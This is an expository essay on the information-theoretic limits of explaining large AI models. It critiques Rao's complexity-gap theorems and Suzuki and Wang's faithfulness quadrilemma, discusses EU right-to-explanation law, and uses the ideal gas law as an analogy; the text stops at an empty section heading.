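The bound is extremely loose. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the formula gives about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. At that rate a person could take in all the weights of a trillion-weight model in about two billionths of a second. Something other than Landauer's principle must prevent people from doing so, and the formula cannot explain why Go experts misjudged one move.

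The link between heat and complexity is also doubtful. Setting every bit on a full trillion-bit disk to zero erases a trillion bits, but a very short program can describe the change. Flipping a random half of the bits takes about a trillion bits to describe, but anyone with the list of flips can undo it, so it need not erase anything. Li postulates the link without proving it.

### Fifty thousand years of reading

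Measurements of human behaviour give a much lower limit. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

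The rates for other activities are within a few multiples of that figure. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a champion who solved one blindfolded had inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The record holder in one memory contest learned 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second. Reading English is at the high end, with 28 to 45 bits a second.

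The rate counts only distinctions that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where the choice of key counts but pressing it a little harder does not. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of them. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking might run at much higher rates. Studying an explanation is a conscious task, so the lower rate applies.

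A person reading 10 bits a second without sleep would need about 50,000 years to get through the 1.6 × 10^13 bits of a trillion-weight model, or about 11,000 years at 45 bits a second. Someone reading 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through about 1.7 × 10^10 bits, roughly a thousandth of the model. Better compression would not close the gap. Qiu and colleagues described much smaller models, trained in a special way, with one bit per weight. If the same were possible for a trillion-weight model, reading it at 10 bits a second would still take more than 3,000 years.

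A direct connection between brain and computer probably wouldn't help a person much in understanding a larger mind. Scientific American reports that Elon Musk hopes such an interface will free the brain from the slowness of speech and writing, but that he would probably be disappointed, because people also remember, decide and imagine at about 10 bits a second. A team of 10,000 people could divide up a system's weights and read them all in about five years, but each member would have read only a tiny part.

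This is good evidence that nobody will ever hold a complete description of a large model in their head, unless it has a far shorter description than anyone has found. It isn't evidence against partial understanding, since scientists constantly use idealised models that leave out nearly all the detail of what they study. Even a short description can be too much work for a person to carry out, as AlphaZero's is. The AI researcher Donald Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both remember and carry out.

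### Whether any subject is closed to us

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. He starts from the universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other computer, and thinks people are similarly universal in the explanations they can create. On this view, a superintelligence could not have a kind of thought that people are unable to understand. It could think faster and remember more, but people can use computers to gain speed and memory too.

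The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. Monkeys may be able to understand things that rats cannot, and humans may understand things that monkeys cannot. Because human brains also evolved, McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to understand everything, and he suggests that we cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness.

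Deutsch's step from computation to explanation is the weak point in his argument. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model by hand and have no idea what its output was about. Universality guarantees that the clerk can do the calculation, but not that he will find a pattern in it. So Deutsch has to rely on the history of science, in which people with roughly the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors have come to understand stars and genes.

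McGinn's comparison is also imperfect, because a rat cannot ask what a prime number is, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness and look for instruments that would help solve it. This does not prove that they will succeed. But a long failure to solve a problem looks much the same whether the problem is beyond human understanding or only hard, so it is difficult to see what would confirm McGinn's suggestion.

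Both sides would have to agree that people can understand each step of a trained network's computation, because each step is arithmetic. They could still disagree about whether the network's larger patterns require concepts that people cannot form. Nobody has shown that any of these patterns do, but Deutsch's argument does not rule it out. His view is also compatible with the 50,000 years, since he claims only that people could understand anything given enough time and memory.

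### Experiments on complexity and comprehension

Experiments can test how quickly comprehension declines as complexity grows, at least for small problems. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman asked people to learn categories from examples. Each category depended on a few features with two possible values, such as colour and shape. Feldman measured a category's complexity by counting how many times features appear in its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not". "Red" scores one. "Red and square, or neither red nor square" scores four. A rule that accepts objects with exactly one or all of three given features scores ten. Across 41 logically distinct types of category, difficulty rose in proportion to this score.

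The result suggests that something like Kolmogorov complexity matters to human learners. The result also depends on which terms the formulas can use. If they could use "an odd number of", the last rule would mention each feature once and score three, yet people find it very hard to learn from examples. Once told the rule in those words, they can apply it by counting. Feldman measured how hard rules are to discover, and following an explanation may be far easier.

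In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others, so that nobody could split the problem into smaller parts. Accuracy and speed fell markedly between three and four interacting variables, and people did no better than chance with five. This result supports Yampolskiy's point about short-term memory better than the figure of seven does. The limit applies to structures that people cannot break down, and an explanation can often avoid those by naming a group of variables.

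New names can themselves make an explanation harder to follow. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Isaac Lage and colleagues gave people sets of if-then rules in two invented settings. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change in the facts would affect it. New concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did, in both settings and on all three tasks. Two explanations of the same length in bits can therefore differ in difficulty.

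Understanding a model may not help people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 participants, most of whom estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either how it combined them or only its predictions. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its estimates, but they were no more inclined to follow them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

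## A 2025 theorem that simpler explanations must sometimes be wrong

People can take in only a limited number of bits, so an explanation of a very complex system has to leave something out for anyone to follow it. In a 2025 paper, Shrisha Rao studies how inaccurate such an explanation must be.

Rao treats the system as a function f and the explanation as another function g, which takes the same inputs and predicts f's output. An explanation is simple enough if its Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is at most some limit k. Rao defines ε_f(k) as the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, and κ_f(δ) as the fewest bits needed to keep the error at or below δ. Both describe the same tradeoff between complexity and error.

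"Error" can mean the worst mismatch on any input or the average mismatch over the inputs the system is likely to meet. For a system that answers yes or no, the average error is the share of answers that the explanation gets wrong. The worst-case error is 1 if the explanation gets any answer wrong and 0 otherwise. Rao uses both, and some of the paper's mistakes come from switching between the two.

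### The complexity gap theorem

Rao's central result is that if g is simpler than f, they differ on at least one input. To prove this, suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also be a program for f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler than f.

Rao states the theorem for explanations that are simpler by more than some constant, but the proof works without the constant. The proof also requires no assumptions about how the system was built or trained, so the theorem applies to a thermostat as well as to a superintelligence.

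It rules out very little, because a single mismatch anywhere satisfies it. Imagine an electronic lock that opens for one randomly chosen 100-bit code. A program that imitates the lock has to contain the code, so it needs about 100 bits. "It never opens" is a much shorter explanation, and it is wrong about one input in 2^100, or roughly one in 10^30. (For a burglar, of course, that is the only input that matters. An error rate measures how often an explanation fails and ignores what the failure costs.)

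A larger gap in complexity forces more mismatches, but not many. If g is wrong about m inputs of a yes-or-no system, then g and a list of those inputs together describe f completely. With n-bit inputs, the list takes about mn bits, so m must be at least about (K(f) − K(g))/n. If an explanation is a billion bits shorter than the system and the inputs are 10,000 bits long, the explanation must get at least about 100,000 inputs wrong. The number of possible inputs has 3,011 digits, so the guaranteed error rate is practically zero.

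The mismatches may also fall on inputs that never occur. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a newsletter article by The Burden of Proof that accepts Rao's theorem, gives the example of a system that classifies retinal scans. An explanation could be right about every scan a clinic will ever see and wrong only about physically impossible combinations of measurements. The article adds that this protection lasts only while the system receives the same kinds of inputs. A new group of patients, or an attacker looking for the mismatches, could end it.

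Rao's lemma would exclude this case. It states that any explanation simpler than f has a positive average error, even when some inputs have no chance of occurring. The lemma is false, because a system could answer "no" to every input that can occur and give patternless answers to the rest. "It always answers no" is far simpler than that system and has an average error of zero. In the proof, Rao recovers f from a simpler function by correcting its answers on the impossible inputs. He assumes that these corrections are short, but they can be nearly as long as f. Rao's next theorem, that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits, therefore holds for the worst-case error but not for the average error.

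### How fast the error falls

In practice, it matters how accurate an explanation of a given length can be. Rao's strongest result on this question concerns random functions, which assign an answer to each of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs by a coin toss. Rao claims that for almost all of these functions, any explanation more than about n bits shorter than the full table of answers, which is 2^n bits long, is wrong at least 25% of the time.

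This claim can't be right. With n = 10, there are 1,024 inputs, and the claim covers explanations of up to about 1,000 bits. An explanation could store the first 614 answers and give "no" for the other 410 inputs. It would need only 614 bits plus a short fixed program, and it would be wrong on roughly half of those 410 inputs, or 20% of all inputs.

The slip is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly shows that any one explanation, fixed in advance, has a chance of at most e^(−2^n/8) of agreeing with a random function on more than three-quarters of the inputs. That is the same as 2^(−0.18 × 2^n). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is below

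2^(k+1) × 2^(−0.18 × 2^n).

This product is tiny when k is well below 0.18 × 2^n. But Rao sets k close to 2^n, which makes the product about 2^(0.82 × 2^n), and a bound far above 1 does not limit a probability. The theorem still holds with 0.18 × 2^n in place of 2^n. For 1,024 inputs, 25% error is then unavoidable only for explanations of up to roughly 185 bits.

The exact trade-off comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study how far one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable. Its rate-distortion curve gives the least number of bits for each level of error. For a random yes-or-no function the curve is

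bits per input = 1 − h(δ), where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

Here δ is the share of wrong answers, between 0 and 1/2, and h is the binary entropy, the average information in a coin toss that lands heads with probability δ.

The formula comes from a counting argument. If an explanation may be wrong about a share δ of N inputs, it can serve for every function that differs from it on at most δN inputs. There are about 2^(h(δ)N) such functions. Since there are 2^N functions in total, covering them all takes at least 2^((1 − h(δ))N) explanations, and telling that many apart takes (1 − h(δ))N bits. Shannon showed that for large N hardly any more bits are needed.

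The figures below are for 1,024 inputs. The last column is for the simple method of copying part of the table and answering "no" everywhere else.

| Error allowed | Wrong answers | Bits per input | Fewest bits | Bits if copying part of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 256 | 0.19 | 193 | 512 |
| 10% | 102 | 0.53 | 544 | 819 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.92 | 941 | 1,004 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

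At this size, the true minimum is a few bits higher, and every figure excludes the fixed program that reads the explanation. The early bits remove the most wrong answers. The first 193 cut the number from 512 to 256, while the last 83 remove only ten.

An explanation that reached the minimum would be useless to a person. It would be a number identifying one entry in a catalogue of about 2^193 ready-made tables. A computer could in principle rebuild the catalogue from a short program, but nobody could look anything up in it. Anyone can read the half-copied table, though it needs more than twice as many bits.

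This curve shows how complex an explanation must be to reach a given accuracy when the function has no pattern. A function with regularities, such as the test for even numbers, can have a far simpler explanation that is just as accurate. For a particular system, the complexity needed depends on how much of its behaviour is pattern and how much is noise.

The error can also fall abruptly as explanations get longer. Imagine a system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and a secret list of some of them. It answers "yes" when an even number of the inputs on the list are yeses, and "no" otherwise. A program of just over 1,000 bits can contain the list and predict every answer. But any one program can agree with the system more than 51% of the time for at most 2,500 of the 2^1000 possible lists. There are fewer than 2^970 programs shorter than 970 bits, so together they can exceed 51% for fewer than one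 list in 400,000. For nearly every list, then, even the best explanation shorter than 970 bits is hardly better than guessing, although one of just over 1,000 bits is perfect.

Rao proves that, for smooth functions, each extra bit of explanation beyond some length reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This holds trivially, because the error reaches zero once the explanation is as long as K(f) and stays there. The theorem does not establish diminishing returns for shorter explanations, which are the only ones of interest.

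Another of Rao's bounds relies on the claim that a function g with a description of K(g) bits can carry at most about K(g) bits of information from its input to its output. A program that copies its input is a counterexample. It is a few characters long, but if its input is a million coin tosses, its output carries a million bits of information about them.

### Smooth functions with many inputs

Many systems take numbers as inputs and output a number, such as a credit score. Rao considers L-Lipschitz functions, whose outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. One can explain such a function by dividing the input space into small cubes and giving one output value for each.

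Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the explanation may be off by up to 0.1. With one input, five cells are enough. Two inputs take 8 × 8 = 64 cells by Rao's construction, and ten inputs take 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion. Rao shows that for d inputs, about (L/δ)^d values are enough, multiplied by a factor that depends on d.

That is an upper limit on the number of bits an explanation needs. To show that high-dimensional systems are hard to explain, Rao needs a lower limit, and the one in the paper is wrong. Rao claims that, for every L-Lipschitz function, an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times L × 2^(−k/d). But a function that always outputs 0.5 is L-Lipschitz, and a single number explains it perfectly. The proof wrongly assumes that the output changes as much as the Lipschitz condition allows.

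Even without this mistake, the bound would be too weak to support Rao's conclusion that the exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable. Leaving constants aside, it requires only d × log₂(L/δ) bits. For ten inputs and L/δ = 10, that is about 33 bits, and doubling the number of inputs only doubles it.

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov had found the correct form in 1959. For a fixed number of inputs d, the hardest L-Lipschitz functions need a number of bits proportional to (L/δ)^d. For example, dividing each of ten inputs into four equal parts gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells. The middle of each cell can have either a bump that rises to 0.125 or a dip that falls to −0.125, sloping back to zero at the cell's edges. Every pattern of bumps and dips is a Lipschitz function with L = 1. An explanation that is never off by more than 0.1 must get every bump and dip right, so each pattern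 needs its own explanation. There are 2^1,048,576 patterns, so nearly all of them need about a million bits. With 100 inputs, the same construction needs about 10^60 bits.

These hard functions are again coin tosses spread over a grid. A credit score that adds up 100 weighted descriptors is also smooth, but 100 weights and a constant describe it completely. (Rao's corollary that linear models have a minimum error for every Lipschitz function fails when the function is itself linear.) A system with many inputs can need a long explanation but doesn't always, so the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to explain. That weakens Rao's advice that regulators may need to relax their standards for systems with many inputs.

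Rao also notes that real data rarely fill the whole space of inputs. If a system takes 1,000 numbers but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. Even then, with L = 1 and an error of 0.1, Rao's construction uses on the order of 10^25 boxes, so an explanation short enough to read has to rely on some further regularity in the function.

### Explanations of one neighbourhood

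The best local explanation, which has to work only near one input, never has a larger error than the best global explanation of the same length, because the global explanation also works locally. Rao claims that for a smooth function, a local explanation covering a radius r needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits, however many inputs there are.

For very small neighbourhoods, the claim is essentially correct. If r is no more than δ/L, the output can't change by more than δ, so one number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the region into pieces and describes a program that finds the piece containing the input and returns the right value for it. The program has to store about (Lr/δ)^d values, and Rao leaves out the space they take up. With ten inputs, L = 1, an error of 0.1 and a radius of 0.5, that is 5^10 values, or nearly ten million. The exponential growth with dimension therefore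 returns once the neighbourhood is wide enough for the output to vary by more than δ.

Where the theorem holds, the explanation it provides contains very little information. "Applicants almost identical to you also score about 0.7" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the score is 0.7 or what would raise it. An explanation people can use has to cover the inputs that would change the answer. Some of these explanations are still short, such as that an applicant's income and repayment record were enough for approval. They are short because of how a particular system works, and smoothness alone does not guarantee that they exist.

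### The regulatory impossibility theorem

Rao's best-known conclusion, the regulatory impossibility theorem, is that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. The proof sets a limit, k_human, on the complexity people can handle. Unrestricted systems can exceed any such limit, so some will exceed this one. The complexity gap theorem then implies that every interpretable explanation of those systems has some error.

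The proof still has to show that the error is more than negligible. Rao claims this holds for sufficiently complex systems, but the bound behind the claim is the smallest amount by which a single output could differ from the correct one, which doesn't depend on complexity. If a system reports probabilities to three decimal places, the bound is 0.001 whether the system has ten weights or ten trillion. If outputs can be any real number, the bound is zero.

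The corrected result on random functions supports a weaker theorem. If "unrestricted" means that developers may deploy any function, nearly all the functions they could deploy on long inputs have no short explanation that is even 75% accurate. But developers don't pick functions at random, and by Rao's definition even AlphaZero might count as interpretable, because it has a short description. The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular useful system has a short and accurate explanation.

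Rao sees three options for regulators: restrict how complex systems may be, accept some error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand. Rao recommends stating openly how much error is acceptable, with stricter limits where the risks are higher and different requirements for different purposes. For instance, a regulator auditing a model and a person turned down by it need different explanations. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the flawed proofs.

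### What European law asks for

Rao argues that a rule demanding "full explainability" contradicts itself unless it allows some error. That would be true of a rule that required a short and perfect account of a system too complex to have one, but the European rules on individual decisions require something different.

The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the agency should disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula behind the score.

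In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The agency had to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining. For a credit profile, the court suggested, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

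So the court rejected complete descriptions, the kind Rao's theorem is about, as explanations for the customer. The kind of explanation it suggested instead can be both short and exactly true. For example, "With an income €200 a month higher, you would have passed" concerns only two inputs, so someone with access to the system can check it by running the system twice. That is far easier than checking that a set of features guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. The customer has no such access, but a court or data protection authority may. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to one of them, which then decides how much the customer may see.

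The duty to describe the principles actually applied is more demanding, because principles cover more than one decision. If a lender's system behaved like a table of coin tosses, no short statement of its principles could be accurate. Since complexity is no excuse, the lender would presumably have to use a different system, which amounts to Rao's option of restricting complexity. The ruling also excludes a plausible story that does not match what the system did, and the agency has to explain any difference between its account and the actual result.

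Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, creates a separate right. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of most kinds of system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes. The GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. Article 86 does not require an explanation of how the system would treat everyone else.

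It is less clear whether people can already use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed most duties concerning stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But it left the Act's general starting date unchanged, according to another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The postponed duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so Article 86 appears to have applied since August. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, which gives a company grounds to argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

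## A 2026 inequality linking performance, faithfulness and length

Rao's theorems start from a system that is already complex, and they leave open why a capable system should be. In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang published an inequality that includes how well the system performs, so it bears on that missing premise. They call the result a quadrilemma, because four conditions cannot all hold:

- the system works in a complex environment, where producing the right output from the input usually takes a long program;
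- it performs well;
- its explanation is short enough for a person to understand;
- the explanation is completely faithful, so that a fixed program can calculate the system's behaviour from it.

Three of the conditions are easy to meet if the fourth is given up. In slides for a talk that month, Suzuki and Wang described an AI that replies "I am an AI" to every question. One sentence explains this AI perfectly, but the AI is useless. Another AI repeats whatever the user types, so it performs a trivial task perfectly. The source code and weights of a good chatbot are a faithful explanation that nobody can read. Giving up faithfulness leads to existing tools such as LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a system's behaviour near one input.

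### The terms

For an input x and the right output y, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c.

Q(y | x) is the probability that the system produces y from x. The first term is the negative logarithm of this probability, called the surprisal of y. It is zero if the system was certain to produce y, one bit if the probability was a half, and ten bits if it was 1 in 1,024. Researchers call 1/Q the perplexity, and low perplexity counts as good performance.

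E is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with x, including the probability of every possible output. K(y | x) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of y, the length of the shortest program that prints y given x. The constant c is the same for all systems, inputs and outputs. The inequality also holds on average over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment, and the quadrilemma refers to these averages.

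Suppose that the shortest program for the right answer has 10,000 bits and that the answer's surprisal under the system is 1,000 bits. Ignoring c, the explanation and the logarithmic term must total at least 9,000 bits. The logarithmic term is about 26 bits, so the explanation needs at least 8,974 bits, or about 1,300 characters at seven bits each, which is less than a page.

### Why it holds

The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the right answer.

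1. The fixed interpreting program reads the explanation and calculates the probability of each possible output.
2. These probabilities give every output a code. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, as long as that output's probability. An output's code is the binary digits needed to pick out a stretch of the line inside its segment. If four outputs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codes are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and each is exactly as long as the surprise. Suzuki and Wang's general method needs at most four more bits than the surprise.
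3. The interpreting program, the explanation and the code for y together form a program that prints y from x. The logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends and the code begins.
4. By definition, no program that prints y from x is shorter than K(y | x).

The proof is sound and assumes nothing about how the system works inside. Suzuki and Wang add that one can also cover a system's internal workings by treating its internal values as part of the output.

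### What it requires for one answer

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, the inequality imposes almost no constraint. "Print yes" is a short program, so K(y | x) is at most a small constant, no matter how complicated the system that made the decision is.

Longer answers raise the bound, but a program can always print an answer by containing it, so K(y | x) exceeds the answer's length by at most a small constant. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, quoting that answer is a completely faithful account of what the system does with the question. Anyone who can read the answer can read this explanation, but they will learn nothing from it.

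Quoting a chatbot's reply does not explain it completely faithfully if the chatbot chooses its words partly by chance. A completely faithful explanation would also have to give the probabilities of all the other replies the chatbot might have made. That could take far more space, perhaps as much as the weights, though the inequality does not show that it must.

The performance term has its own weakness, because it measures surprise at one particular text. Suppose the reference answer to a sum is "4" and a system always replies "The answer is 4". The reply is correct, but the system gives the reference answer a probability of zero, so the surprise is infinite and the inequality holds whatever the explanation.

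*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing AI developers' models, arguing that these models get their intelligence from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. One is that it is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A system can get better at these tasks without getting better at predicting anyone's exact words, and in that case the inequality does not require its explanation to get longer.

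### Many answers at once

Suzuki and Wang point out that a global explanation, which covers all inputs, must be at least about as long as a local explanation of any one of them. The bound therefore applies to global explanations too, but it only shows that they must be at least about as long as the most complex single answer requires. Treating many inputs as one long input gives a much stronger bound.

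Suppose a system answers questions from a telephone directory of a million seven-digit numbers that follow no pattern. Each number carries about 23 bits, so the bound for one question is at most about 23 bits. All million questions can be combined into a single input that requires all million numbers as the output. A global explanation of the original system also explains this combined version if a short loop is added. The inequality counts the explanation once, but the output's complexity is now about 23 million bits. If the system is always right, its surprise is zero and the explanation has to supply nearly all of those bits.

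The bound is lower when the system performs worse. If the system knows only the first five digits and guesses the last two, its surprise is 6.6 bits per question. Over all the questions, this accounts for 6.6 million of the 23 million bits, so the explanation needs only about 16.6 million.

If a system always gives the same output to the same input, the bound grows with the bundle until it reaches roughly the complexity of the whole function. It then stops growing, because a program that computes the function can produce every further answer. In this form the inequality gives the same limit as Rao's, that a perfect explanation needs as many bits as the system's own Kolmogorov complexity. It also gives a reason why a good system would be complex, which is that the right answers are complex. If the right answers follow a simple rule, as in the test for even numbers, bundling adds almost nothing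 to the bound.

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* derives a similar limit from a finite record of inputs and outputs. The limit applies to explanations that someone can run and check without access to the original model. Any exact explanation of this kind can be turned into a program that reproduces the record, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. Its length must include everything needed to use it, including decoders, the rule for deciding which inputs it covers, and corrections for the cases it gets wrong. In experiments on several models, this total length was much larger than the part a reader would normally see.

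In Suzuki and Wang's proof, the constant c is more than three times the length of the program that interprets the explanation. This hardly matters if the explanation is computer code in the same language used to measure complexity. But for explanations in ordinary English, the interpreter would have to turn sentences into exact probabilities, and the closest program we have today is another language model. With a one-gigabyte interpreter, c would exceed 24 billion bits. A more careful proof could reduce c to about eight billion bits, but the inequality would still place no constraint on a system less complex than that. The theorem is therefore much stronger for explanations written as code than for explanations in English.

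### Complexity that is only chance

Some of the complexity on the right-hand side has nothing to do with explanation. Suppose a system must predict the record of 1,000 coin tosses. Nearly every record has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the environment counts as complex. The best possible system gives each record a probability of 2^−1000, so its surprise is also 1,000 bits. The surprise accounts for all the complexity, and the sentence "every record is equally likely" explains the system completely.

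The same cancellation happens in general. The entropy of an environment is the average surprise of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and no other predictor can have a lower average. A theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) places the average complexity of the outputs between the entropy and the entropy plus the complexity of the probability distribution, up to a constant. Since the system's average surprise is at least the entropy, the inequality can never require an explanation much longer than a description of the true distribution. Bundling does not change this, because chance adds as much to the surprise as to the complexity.

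Suzuki and Wang's Proposition 7 proves that surprise does not always cover the complexity. If it did, their theorem would have no consequences for explanations. For example, an environment might have only one possible output, a fixed string of a million patternless bits. The entropy is zero because the output is certain, yet the output has a complexity of about a million bits. A system that always produces the string has no surprise, but a faithful explanation of the system has to contain the string.

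The example works because the distribution is complex. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) makes the same point about a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most one bit, but the messages can be arbitrarily complex. Proposition 7 therefore shows that such environments are possible, but not that any real task is one. The telephone directory is of this type because its numbers are fixed but have no pattern. Ordinary writing mixes fixed facts with free choices of wording, and nobody knows how to separate the two exactly.

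Suzuki and Wang explain in an appendix why they did not use the complexity of the true distribution as their measure of the environment. If an explanation is shorter than that complexity by more than a constant, the system cannot match the distribution perfectly, so it cannot reach the lowest possible surprise. But it can still come arbitrarily close.

To prove this, they start with a simple distribution that gives the possible outputs probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. They then move a tiny amount of probability, δ, from the first output to another that takes an enormous number of bits to name. Anyone with the new distribution could find the favoured output by comparing it with the old one, so the new distribution is at least about as complex as that output's name. A system that ignores the change has a very short explanation, and its extra surprise shrinks with the square of δ.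 (The published proof needs a small repair, because the program that finds the favoured output uses δ, which is chosen only after the program's length has been treated as fixed. Comparing the two distributions at ever finer precision finds the output without δ.)

A system with a short and completely faithful explanation can therefore perform almost perfectly in an environment whose exact details are extremely complex. The quadrilemma applies only if the complexity affects outputs that the system often has to get right.

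### What Suzuki and Wang conclude

Suzuki and Wang think that most applications of large models meet this condition. They point out that programs could not generate text well enough until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program can do this. They call this a hypothesis and accept that no calculation can confirm it. The history fits their view, but it would look the same if a short program existed that nobody had found or that took too long to run.

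Suzuki and Wang argue that in a complex environment, people will not give up good performance or readable explanations, so they have to give up complete faithfulness. In their view, explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and AI governance should assume that explanations will never be completely faithful. They allow an exception where a simpler substitute model is acceptable, since lower performance may make a completely faithful explanation possible.

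The bundled inequality supports this advice for global explanations of systems that have absorbed a great many unrelated facts. But "always" is too strong for single decisions, where the bound is close to zero. A regulator who took "always" literally might excuse a lender from giving an exact reason that fits in one sentence. The theorem also does not show that the parts that matter have short explanations, which has to be established for each system.

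Suzuki and Wang name two limits of their paper. It covers only complete faithfulness, so it sets no minimum length for an explanation that is right 99% of the time. It also ignores computing time, though language models and image generators use the same weights repeatedly. Suzuki and Wang suggest studying tasks for which every correct program must run for a long time.

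## A box of gas and the value of leaving things out

Suzuki and Wang want explanations to cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. For some enormously complicated systems, those parts can be described in one line. A litre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Physicists can calculate from the entropy of air that specifying the exact state of all these molecules would take about 34 bits per molecule, or 8 × 10^23 bits in total. That is 50 billion times the size of a trillion-weight language model. A person taking in 10 bits a second would need about 2.5 million billion years to read the full description.

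The pressure of the same air follows from the ideal gas law,

pV = NkT,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature above absolute zero and k Boltzmann's constant. If someone halves the volume and keeps the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. Nobody has to know where a single molecule is.

The law works because pressure is an average over a huge number of impacts on the walls. An average over N independent contributions typically varies by about 1/√N of its value. For a litre of air, that is less than one part in 100 billion.

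### What the gas law loses

The ideal gas law leaves out where each molecule is and how fast it is moving, and hardly anyone misses that information. It also leaves out what the molecules are. Pure nitrogen at the same temperature, with the same number of molecules per litre, has the same pressure as air, but a person who breathed it would soon pass out. The law is right about pressure but useless to someone who wants to know whether a room is safe to enter.

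In some conditions, the law is wrong about pressure too. It treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but real molecules take up space and attract one another slightly, which matters when they are crowded together or moving slowly. Air turns liquid at about −194 °C, which the law does not predict. Johannes van der Waals improved the law in 1873 by adding two constants, one for the attraction between molecules and one for their size.

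*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) simulates a gas of 128 particles that attract each other at a distance and repel each other up close. The paper counts the ideal gas law as a valid explanation of this gas in ordinary conditions, but an invalid one at high density or low temperature. An engineer who knows these limits can rely on the law within them.

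### Two-part descriptions

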